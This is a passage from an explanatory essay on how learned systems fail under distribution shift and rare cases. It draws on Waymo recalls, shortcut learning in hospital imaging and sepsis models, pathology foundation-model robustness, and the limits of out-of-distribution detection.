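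More pictures of school buses might therefore not have prevented the violations. Training would have needed examples in which two rules conflict, such as stopping for a bus and keeping out of its way. To avoid the hand-signal crash, the car would have had to remember an instruction after the officer disappeared from view. Both cases are new combinations of familiar parts, like Koopman's stop sign in a worker's hand, but some of the parts are rules and past events rather than visible objects.

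The school-bus fault also came from a change Waymo made to its software, not from a change in the buses. In the earlier estimate of the unseen mass, r × T, r counted only new types of situation. For failures, r should also include familiar situations that an update causes the car to mishandle. Frequent software releases may shorten T, the time it takes to learn a new type, but each one could also raise r.

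Waymo's filings provide some real values of T. For school buses, eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update. The update took 11 weeks for freeway construction zones and 26 weeks from the crash for hand signals. These figures are lower limits where the fix did not fully work, and they exclude the time before anyone noticed the problem.

### A new domain and fixes that did not hold

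Freeways are a different operating domain from city streets, and Waymo's experience on city streets did not fully prepare its cars for them. Both have construction zones, but those on freeways have ramp-closure signs, long rows of cones and fast traffic. An estimate of how often a fleet meets new types of situation applies only to the domain where the fleet collected the data, so a car that meets very few new types on city streets could still meet many on a freeway.

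This makes Waymo's surface-street crash rate weak evidence about freeways. Quartz (2026) reports a similar objection from analysts, who note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo describes the November recalls as standard steps in its expansion to "more complex driving environments". Expansion explains why new failures appeared on freeways, but not why cars were again entering closed lanes three months after the company repaired their response to construction zones.

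The later incidents may have had different causes from the earlier ones. A car can enter a closed part of the road because it fails to recognise cones or because it overtakes a rolling roadblock, and a patch that improves cone recognition will not prevent the second error. The school bus violations could also differ in cause, since a software change to the rule about priority vehicles cannot correct a wrong answer from a remote assistant. NHTSA's new investigation is supposed to identify what caused the later ones.

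Waymo's public filings do not show whether the failures had the same cause. If they did, the patch failed, which fits Koopman's warning about retraining. If the causes were different, each patch may have worked, and there were more types of failure than Waymo thought, which fits Koopman's heavy-tail ceiling.

### The same fault in every car

Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of the vehicles had the defect in each of three recalls, which covered 3,067, 3,791 and 3,871 vehicles according to the NHTSA notices. The whole fleet runs the same software, which also helps to explain why failures came in clusters, with five cars entering construction zones in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another.

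In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco stalled hundreds of Waymo cars. A power cut can disable many traffic lights at once, so a problem that one car meets occasionally may affect a large part of the fleet in the same hour.

A crash rate per mile does not measure this risk. Suppose a fleet has N cars, each with probability p of stalling on a given day, and let c be the correlation between any two cars. Then

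variance of the number of stalled cars = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × c]

Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 per cent chance (p) of stalling on a given day, and c is the correlation between any two cars' stalls. Ten cars stall on an average day whatever c is. If the cars fail independently, c is 0 and the standard deviation is about 3 cars, so a day with 20 stalled cars would be rare. If c is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32. If c is 1, no cars stall on 99 days out of 100, on average, and all 1,000 stall on the other day. Ambulances can get round ten stalled cars scattered over a city much more easily than 1,000.

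Shared software also has the advantage that a company can repair every car quickly. Waymo needed 13 days to update how its fleet handled school buses, and nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers who misunderstood the same rule that fast.

Frequent updates make past crash data less informative about the current software. Waymo pools data from all its releases because each one covers too few miles for reliable comparisons. Suppose a release covers 16 million miles in four weeks. At Waymo's usual rate, it would have about 0.2 serious-injury crashes on average. A release twice as dangerous would have about 0.4, and both would probably have none. Waymo therefore has to find a dangerous release by other means, such as simulation or monitoring for violations.

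### Low harm and the trend in crashes

Some evidence supports Waymo's view that these failures are manageable. The company reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn incidents in closed freeway lanes, and the car in the San Antonio flood was empty. One reason for the lack of collisions may be that, as Waymo says in its school-bus filing, a car that makes the wrong driving decision can still detect people and brake for them.

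The evidence on harm is thin, though. Austin and Atlanta had documented 26 illegal passes of stopped school buses by December 2025. If none involved a collision, the collision rate per pass could still be as high as 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Such passes are also dangerous mainly when a child steps out unexpectedly, which may not have happened in any of these cases.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that she stepped out from between two queuing vehicles, and that the car was travelling at 17 miles an hour when it braked and hit her. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. A car that brakes promptly may still have been going too fast for a place where children were likely to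 appear.

The low crash rate is compatible with all these failures because most injury crashes come from more common dangers. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 for the benchmark, and 2 injury crashes involving no other vehicle, compared with 72. Waymo designs its cars not to speed, and their automated driver cannot be drunk or distracted by a phone. If one of the cars seriously injured a child beside a school bus, the number of serious-injury crashes would rise from three to four, and the reduction relative to the benchmark would fall only from 95 to about 93 per cent.

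The benefit is still large. On Waymo's figures, its cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, while the known harm from the recalled faults is small. A city that banned the cars because of these faults would probably have had more injuries on its surface streets. This objection doesn't apply to California's narrower ban on freeway driving, because the evidence of a benefit comes from surface streets.

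Waymo's advantage in serious-injury crashes rose from 92 per cent in its data through December 2025 to 94 per cent in March (Waymo, 2026) and 95 per cent in June. The number of such crashes apparently stayed at about three while the fleet drove another 50 million miles. This is encouraging, but there was about a 50 per cent chance of it happening even if the cars had not improved. The count may also rise later, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report.

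Injury crashes are common enough to give a better indication. In *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, Alvarez (2026) reports a reduction of 707 injury crashes, or 82 per cent, through March, and of 841 through June. These figures imply roughly 28 injury crashes from April to June, or about 0.55 per million miles, compared with about 0.7 before April.

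Much of this fall may come from where the cars drove, because the human benchmark for the additional miles was also lower, at about 3.2 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.9. Waymo's advantage in those three months was therefore about 83 per cent, almost the same as before. These estimates are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. Waymo has kept its advantage while more than doubling its weekly mileage, so new situations on surface streets have not been causing injuries faster than its engineers could deal with them.

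## Medical imaging across hospitals

A diagnostic model can fail when a second hospital adopts it, even if both hospitals treat the same diseases. The inputs change because scanners produce images of different brightness and sharpness, laboratories stain tissue in different shades, and imaging protocols differ. For example, one hospital may X-ray most patients in bed with a portable machine. The frequency of disease may also change if the hospitals see different proportions of sick patients, and the meaning of a diagnosis may change if they record it by different criteria.

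Ordinary pneumonia imaged on an unfamiliar scanner is a common disease in a shifted setting. An uncommon tumour or a patient with unusual anatomy is a rare case, and may be missing from every hospital's data. As with driving, collecting more data at the same hospital helps only with the rare cases.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained image classifiers on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on new patients. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing,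 and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, far above its score at either hospital alone. This was because 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at NIH. In about 73 per cent of random pairs of one sick and one healthy patient from the pooled data, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all these pairs right. Another 25 per cent of pairs come from the same hospital, and the rule gets half of those right by guessing. Its AUC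 is therefore about 0.86, although it uses no information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

A classifier can easily learn this rule. When the researchers trained one to identify the hospital, it was right for over 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. They then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5 per cent of patients overall. If both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the model performed consistently in Indiana. If one had 9 per cent and the other 1 per cent, the model did better on new patients from those two hospitals, but not on patients from Indiana.

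Even so, the model trained on both hospitals scored highest in Indiana, so broader data may have helped despite the misleading signal. The evidence is weak because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for that score runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The labels may also have meant different things in each dataset. NIH applied handwritten rules to radiologists' reports, the researchers trained a language-processing program on 405 reports to label the Mount Sinai X-rays, and people labelled the Indiana X-rays.

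### Shortcuts and hidden subgroups

Hospital identity served as a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Researchers found many more shortcuts in models for diagnosing COVID-19. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* notes that most published papers took their X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from a database of children aged 1 to 5 in Guangzhou. A model that had to separate these X-rays from those of adults with COVID-19 could score well by distinguishing children from adults.

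Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined what models that detect COVID-19 from X-rays had learned in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). They highlighted the parts of an image that influence a prediction, and used generative networks to alter an X-ray so that the prediction changed. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) summarises their finding that high-performing systems often relied on shortcuts. One was the text that hospitals print on X-rays outside the lungs, which varies between hospitals.

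A shortcut can also cause failures within a single hospital. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

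Untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. Patients without a drain were under-represented in the data, where 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had one. This makes them an edge case in Koopman's sense, even though they were not rare in the clinic, since every patient with a drain was once without one.

In an example from the same study that is closer to true rarity, a model detected 98.1 per cent of hip fractures overall, but 91.1 per cent of cervical fractures and 90.0 per cent of subtle ones. The difference is statistically significant but rests on few patients. The model missed about 7 of 81 cervical fractures and 4 of 38 subtle ones.

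Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call these groups *hidden* because the label "pneumothorax" or "fracture" does not distinguish them. They tried three ways of finding them:

- Experts can list the subgroups in advance and label the test cases accordingly, but new treatments and diseases make any such list go out of date.
- A radiologist can look for patterns in the errors, as with the chest drains, but may overlook a subgroup with few cases.
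- A program can sort cases into clusters by the model's internal features. In the pneumothorax data, 17 per cent of cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84 per cent in the low-error cluster. The method did not usefully separate subgroups in X-rays of limbs.

Hospital records often do not help developers find a model's failures. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the patient information developers have, such as age or sex.

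### The Epic sepsis model

Similar failures occur outside imaging. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 27,697 patients and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had claimed 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

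Part of the gap came from how Epic labeled sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors prescribe them when they already suspect an infection, so a prescription can act as a shortcut, much like a chest drain.

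The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

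Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had tuned the new version locally. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had also changed the type of model and the methods behind it, so the study does not isolate the effect of local tuning.

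The four systems still differed after local tuning. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the alert threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more of its cases. Even at Michigan's own threshold, only 13 per cent of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. The study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, up to 30 per cent of the cases at one site. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original version.

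### Pathology models that recognise the hospital

The sepsis model was small and narrow, so its failures are weak evidence about foundation models. Pathology is a better test. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has cut, stained and scanned. Developers pretrain a pathology foundation model on a very large number of unlabelled scans, and it learns to turn each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A hospital can then train a simple classifier on the embeddings with relatively few labelled cases.

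Pretraining rewards the model for capturing any recurring pattern, which includes the laboratory's staining as well as the disease. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured which pattern dominates. For each of 2,000 image patches, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and calculated

robustness index = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same medical centre)

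Of ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. The researchers also examined the neighbours that led a simple classifier to the wrong cancer type. If the medical centre had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch. For the Phikon-v2 model, more than 95 per cent of the closest ones came from the same centre.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) extended this work into a public benchmark, PathoROB, and found deficits in all 20 models tested. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led the study, reports that classifiers could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on a revised index that runs from 0 to 1.

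Scale seems to improve robustness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and training set size, and BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data were among the best. But newer models are not always more robust. In de Jong and colleagues' tests, Virchow2 scored higher than Virchow (1.2 against 0.93), while Phikon-v2 scored lower than Phikon (0.74 against 0.84). *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* finds that the diversity of the training data matters more than its volume, as Fang and colleagues found for CLIP.

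An average index can hide a group of images for which the hospital still dominates. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, therefore scored each image separately. Let S be the average distance from an image's embedding to its five nearest neighbours with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and D the average distance to its five nearest with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. Then

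margin = (D − S) / (D + S)

A negative margin means that the hospital outweighs the disease. In one data set of tumour and normal tissue, the share of images without a positive margin ranged from 9 per cent for GenBio-PathFM to 99 per cent for Hibou-L. On the same data set, a vision model trained on ordinary photographs had a higher median margin than 11 of the pathology models, although it was slightly worse than all 11 at recognising tumours. On all three benchmarks, the worst tenth of images had a negative average margin for each of the 20 models.

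### Whether hospital signatures change diagnoses

A model can encode which hospital an image came from without harm if the classifier built on it ignores that information. This becomes dangerous when the hospital correlates with the diagnosis in the classifier's training data. BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

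Grisi and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on data in which they gradually tied diagnosis to hospital. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three benchmarks. On hospitals missing from the classifiers' training data, the correlations were weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85. In a similar test on prostate biopsies, four models that analyse whole slides lost between 6.5 and 24.5 per cent of their above-chance performance on average. These experiments show that the mechanism can cause wrong diagnoses, but not how often it does so in patients, because the researchers created the link between hospital and disease deliberately.

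Developers can reduce the problem after pretraining. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that this fine-tuning raised the PathoROB index of every model tested by 0.05 to 0.37, with most ending near 0.9. The models remained about as good at grouping images by disease. Aignostics, a company that helped build PathoROB, claims in *Atlas 2* (2026) that its own models are the most robust. Independent tests on other data would make that claim more convincing, since developers can tune a model to a known benchmark.

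These measures also depend on knowing what to look for. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that their margin requires a label for each source of variation, such as the hospital, and cannot reveal a source that nobody has identified. A change in how one laboratory fixes its tissue could therefore go undetected if nobody has thought to record it.

### Rare tumours from many laboratories

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, make it possible to separate rarity from shift. They studied 14 diagnoses, consisting of sarcomas, which make up less than 2 per cent of cancers, and tumours that resemble them. They trained classifiers on slides that one specialist London hospital had stained and scanned. Then they tested them on new slides from the same laboratory and on 813 slides from many institutions, 74 in the full collection. These are the average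 accuracies across the 14 diagnoses:

| Model | Same laboratory | Many institutions |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% |
| ResNet50 (no pathology pretraining) | 82.1% | 46.6% |

Broad pretraining reduced the loss from about 36 percentage points for ResNet50 to about 6 for TITAN and Virchow. The tumours are rare in the population, but the researchers had collected about 100 cases of each diagnosis, so the loss comes from the change of setting, not from rarity. Some of the loss may also come from harder cases, if other hospitals had sent their slides to the specialists for a second opinion.

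Adding 121 slides from the outside institutions to the 835 training slides significantly improved four of the seven models. The other three, TITAN, Virchow and PRISM, did not improve significantly, but their performance had dropped less in the first place.

Chai and colleagues tested the effect of rarity by reducing the number of training cases. With one slide per diagnosis, TITAN classified more than 75 per cent of test slides correctly, and most of the foundation models passed 80 per cent with eight slides per diagnosis. This supports the claim that pretrained models need far fewer examples of a rare disease. But these classifiers can output only 14 diagnoses, so a patient with any other kind of tumour will be given one of those 14. A hospital that sees such a tumour once a decade cannot rely on few-shot learning unless someone has already added the diagnosis to the list.

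### Breast screening as a stable setting

The most favourable clinical evidence comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which radiologists may have missed earlier, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it).

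MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine. The German PRAIM study covered 463,094 women at 12 sites with machines from several manufacturers, and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the study was not randomised, but its results suggest that the benefit does not depend on one type of machine.

Under Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, learned systems should do well in breast screening. Screening programmes take the same standard views of each breast, look mainly for cancer, confirm it by biopsy and have plenty of data from past rounds. By contrast, a chest X-ray in an emergency department can show dozens of conditions, and the patient may be lying down or connected to tubes.

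The human reader is another possible explanation. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial does not show how the software would handle a woman with unusual anatomy or a rare tumour on its own. Testing software alone in screening, and software with a radiologist in emergency departments, would help separate the explanations. The software alone should do better if stability matters most, and the software with a radiologist should do better if the reader matters most.

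### Recalibration, retraining and approval

A hospital can correct for changed frequencies without retraining a model, provided that the disease looks the same on its images:

corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of disease at the new hospital / odds of disease in the training data)

Suppose a model trained at Mount Sinai, where 34.2 per cent of X-rays showed pneumonia, gives a patient in Indiana an 80 per cent chance of having it. Only 1 per cent of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the corrected chance is about 7 per cent. This correction makes the probabilities more realistic but does not change the order of the patients. The AUC depends only on that order, so recalibration could not have raised the AUC of 0.815 that Zech and colleagues reported for Indiana. Raising it would have required a better model, perhaps one retrained on local cases.

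Monitoring can tell a hospital when to recalibrate or retrain a model, but it works much better for shifts than for rare diseases. Suppose a new scanner lowers the share of cases that a model detects from 90 to 70 per cent. For a disease with 1,000 cases a year, the model would miss about 300 instead of 100, which staff would soon notice if they checked the diagnoses. For a disease with ten cases a year, it would miss about three instead of one. Even with the old scanner, it would miss three or more in about 7 per cent of years, so the hospital might need several years of data to be confident that something was wrong.

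Repairs may also require a regulator's permission. The US Food and Drug Administration allows a manufacturer seeking approval for a device to submit a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks and how the manufacturer will test them. It can include adjustments for individual hospitals. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, which shortens the time between discovering a problem and fixing it. Significant changes outside the plan, such as fixes the manufacturer did not foresee, generally still need a new application.

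## Whether a system can detect that an input is unfamiliar

A system must detect that an input is unusual before a car can slow down for a strange scene or a hospital can send an unusual scan to a specialist. Koopman's first condition for remote assistance was that the car can detect when it needs help. Most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors score each input and flag it if the score passes a threshold, but they differ in what the score measures.

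### Scores from a classifier's outputs

An image classifier calculates one number for each category it knows, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits f_1 to f_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k | x) = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

The simplest detector takes the highest probability the classifier assigns to any category, the *maximum softmax probability*, and flags the input if it is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this method, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as hard to beat. This probability measures how strongly the classifier favours one known category over the others. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to divide 100 per cent between them, so it may label an aeroplane a dog with 99 per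 cent confidence.

The *energy score* uses the same logits without forcing them to add up to 1:

E(x) = −log(e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

Suppose one image has logits of 11, 5 and 4, and another has 7, 1 and 0. Both have a maximum softmax probability of 99.7 per cent because the gaps between their logits are the same, but their energies are about −11 and −7. Energy measures the total evidence for the known categories, which is weaker for the second image. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example, in which an ordinary image and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

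Some categories get larger logits than others on ordinary images, regardless of the evidence in a particular image. *TriScore* (2026) corrects the energy score for this by subtracting each category's average logit before calculating the energy.

### Distance from the training data

Before it calculates logits, a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Distance-based detectors compare a new image's features, z, with those of the training images. The *Mahalanobis distance* summarises each category c by its average features, μ_c, and uses a matrix Σ that describes how features vary within categories:

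score = smallest value, over all categories c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix gives a deviation more weight in features that vary little across ordinary images. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first and 0.25 in the second. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) calculates such a score at several layers of the network and combines the results.

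*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every image's feature vector to the same length and measures the distance from a new image to its k-th nearest training image. A large distance suggests that the new image is unfamiliar. This method makes no assumptions about the shape of the data, so it can be used even when a category doesn't form a single cluster, but the system has to store the features of its training images.

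Both methods depend on the features that the network learned for its original task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could flag dogs. The distance ranked dogs above ordinary images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for them almost completely overlapped.

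### Density from generative models

A generative model can estimate p(x), the probability density of an image x under the training distribution. Flagging images with low density seems the most direct way to detect novelty, because it doesn't depend on any set of categories.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether generative models can detect unfamiliar images. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses, and then gave it pictures of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 values, so the model rated a typical house number about 2^3300 times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.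 Two other types of generative model trained on CIFAR-10 also rated the house numbers as more likely. A model trained on house numbers correctly rated CIFAR-10 photographs as less likely than house numbers.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images. A biased coin shows how a simple outcome can be the most likely one and still be suspicious. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. Yet almost every real sequence has around 600 heads, and anyone who saw 1,000 would suspect a different coin.

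Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed, in the follow-up paper *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), checking whether an input's likelihood is typical rather than high. This caught several of the cases that had fooled the original method. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021), Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject the typicality explanation and attribute the failures to the models' inaccurate density estimates.

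Even a perfect estimate of density under the training distribution would not be enough, according to Li and colleagues, because that density does not indicate where novel inputs lie. Suppose a sensor's ordinary readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and novel readings follow the same curve centred on 2. A density detector treats readings of −2 and 2 alike because they are equally likely among ordinary readings, even though 2 is about 3,000 times as likely as −2 among novel ones.

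### Near and far novelty

Researchers distinguish *near* novelty, which resembles the known categories, from *far* novelty, which differs greatly in content or style. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 detection methods on both. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, near novelty consisted of other small photographs of objects, and far novelty included handwritten digits, textures and landscapes. These are the AUCs for the scores described above and for ASH, a method that simplifies the network's internal activity before calculating a score:

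| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

Of these five detectors, ASH performed best on ImageNet and worst on CIFAR-10, so a developer can't simply adopt the detector with the highest published score.

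The gap between near and far novelty on ImageNet comes partly from how the researchers built the benchmark. ImageNet's 1,000 categories are so varied that the researchers found it hard to define "near" by content, so they grouped the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. On CIFAR-10, where they grouped by content, the gaps are much smaller. On the related CIFAR-100, the maximum softmax probability did slightly better on near novelty (0.803) than on far (0.778). How similar an input looks to a person therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a detector will miss it.

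Zhang and colleagues also added blurred, restyled and resampled pictures of known categories to the ordinary ImageNet images. A detector of new categories should accept a blurred dog as a dog, but most methods lost more than 10 points of AUC when the new categories resembled the known ones. The AUC for maximum softmax probability fell from 0.760 to 0.608. In a hospital, such a detector might flag ordinary patients' scans because they came from a new scanner.

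Broad pretraining helped detection on the same benchmark. DINOv2, a vision model pretrained without labels, beat a classifier trained only on ImageNet in every comparison. CLIP did much better on far novelty, but its results on near novelty were mixed. Few existing detectors worked with CLIP, so these early tests may understate what vision-language models can do.

A detector built on CLIP can compare an image with the names of the known categories and flag it if none matches clearly. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) cites some later methods that also use "negative labels", which are names for things outside those categories. If a picture of an elephant matches "elephant" better than any word for normal traffic, the detector can flag it without any elephant pictures from the fleet. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses multimodal large language models for the same task.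 Negative labels should help more with unfamiliar things that already have names than with a new road marking that nobody has described.

### Why no detector works for every novelty

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended their prize-winning *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), which asked when training on ordinary data alone can produce a good detector. They describe the inputs that a system meets in use as a mixture:

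inputs in use = (1 − π) × ordinary distribution + π × novel distribution

The training data come only from the ordinary distribution, while the inputs in deployment are a mixture of ordinary and novel ones, with an unknown share π of novel inputs. Detection is *learnable* for a set of such mixtures if a single training method gets arbitrarily close to the best possible performance on all of them as the training data grow.

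Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if it must work for every possible mixture of ordinary and novel inputs, because the two may overlap. Suppose a certain grey patch on the road is usually a shadow in ordinary data. In one city, the novel inputs include oil spills that look exactly like it, and in another they do not. The best response to the patch differs between the cities, but the training data are the same, so no method can learn the best response for both.

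Detection can be impossible even when ordinary and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues show that, for detectors based on standard fully connected networks, detection in this case is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With a finite number, enough data would eventually include every ordinary input, and the detector could flag the rest. Digital images are technically finite in number, but no fleet could record all the ordinary ones. Detection is more feasible in theory for far novelty, where unfamiliar images clearly differ from ordinary ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different detectors for different scenarios and not expect one to work universally.

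Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove a related result, that no method can guarantee better than random performance without assumptions about which novelties matter. Suppose, for example, that a car's camera freezes and keeps sending the image that the detector scores as most ordinary. These inputs follow a very different distribution from normal driving, yet the detector scores each one as more ordinary than almost any normal frame, so its AUC is close to zero. A separate check for repeated frames would easily catch this fault, but an engineer would have to anticipate the fault to add one.

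In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the existing theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several negative results become positive under *non-uniform* learnability, a weaker standard in which the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. This advances the theory, but it may not help a developer decide when to stop collecting data, because the developer does not know which case applies.

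These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every novelty, but they do not prove that detection fails on real roads. Most natural novelties are probably not the worst possible ones for a given detector, though a person trying to evade it may look for those. Developers still need some assumption about what the novelties will be like, and in an open world they cannot check it by listing the novelties.

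When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best separated ordinary images from a particular set of novel ones, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC rose by over 10 points on average. But in their example, the features chosen for one set made the detector worse at recognising the other sets of novel images.

### Novelty, uncertainty and error

Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not fix these detectors, because the detectors do not measure the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. The maximum softmax probability measures uncertainty about which known category is correct, and a distance score measures whether the features are unusual.

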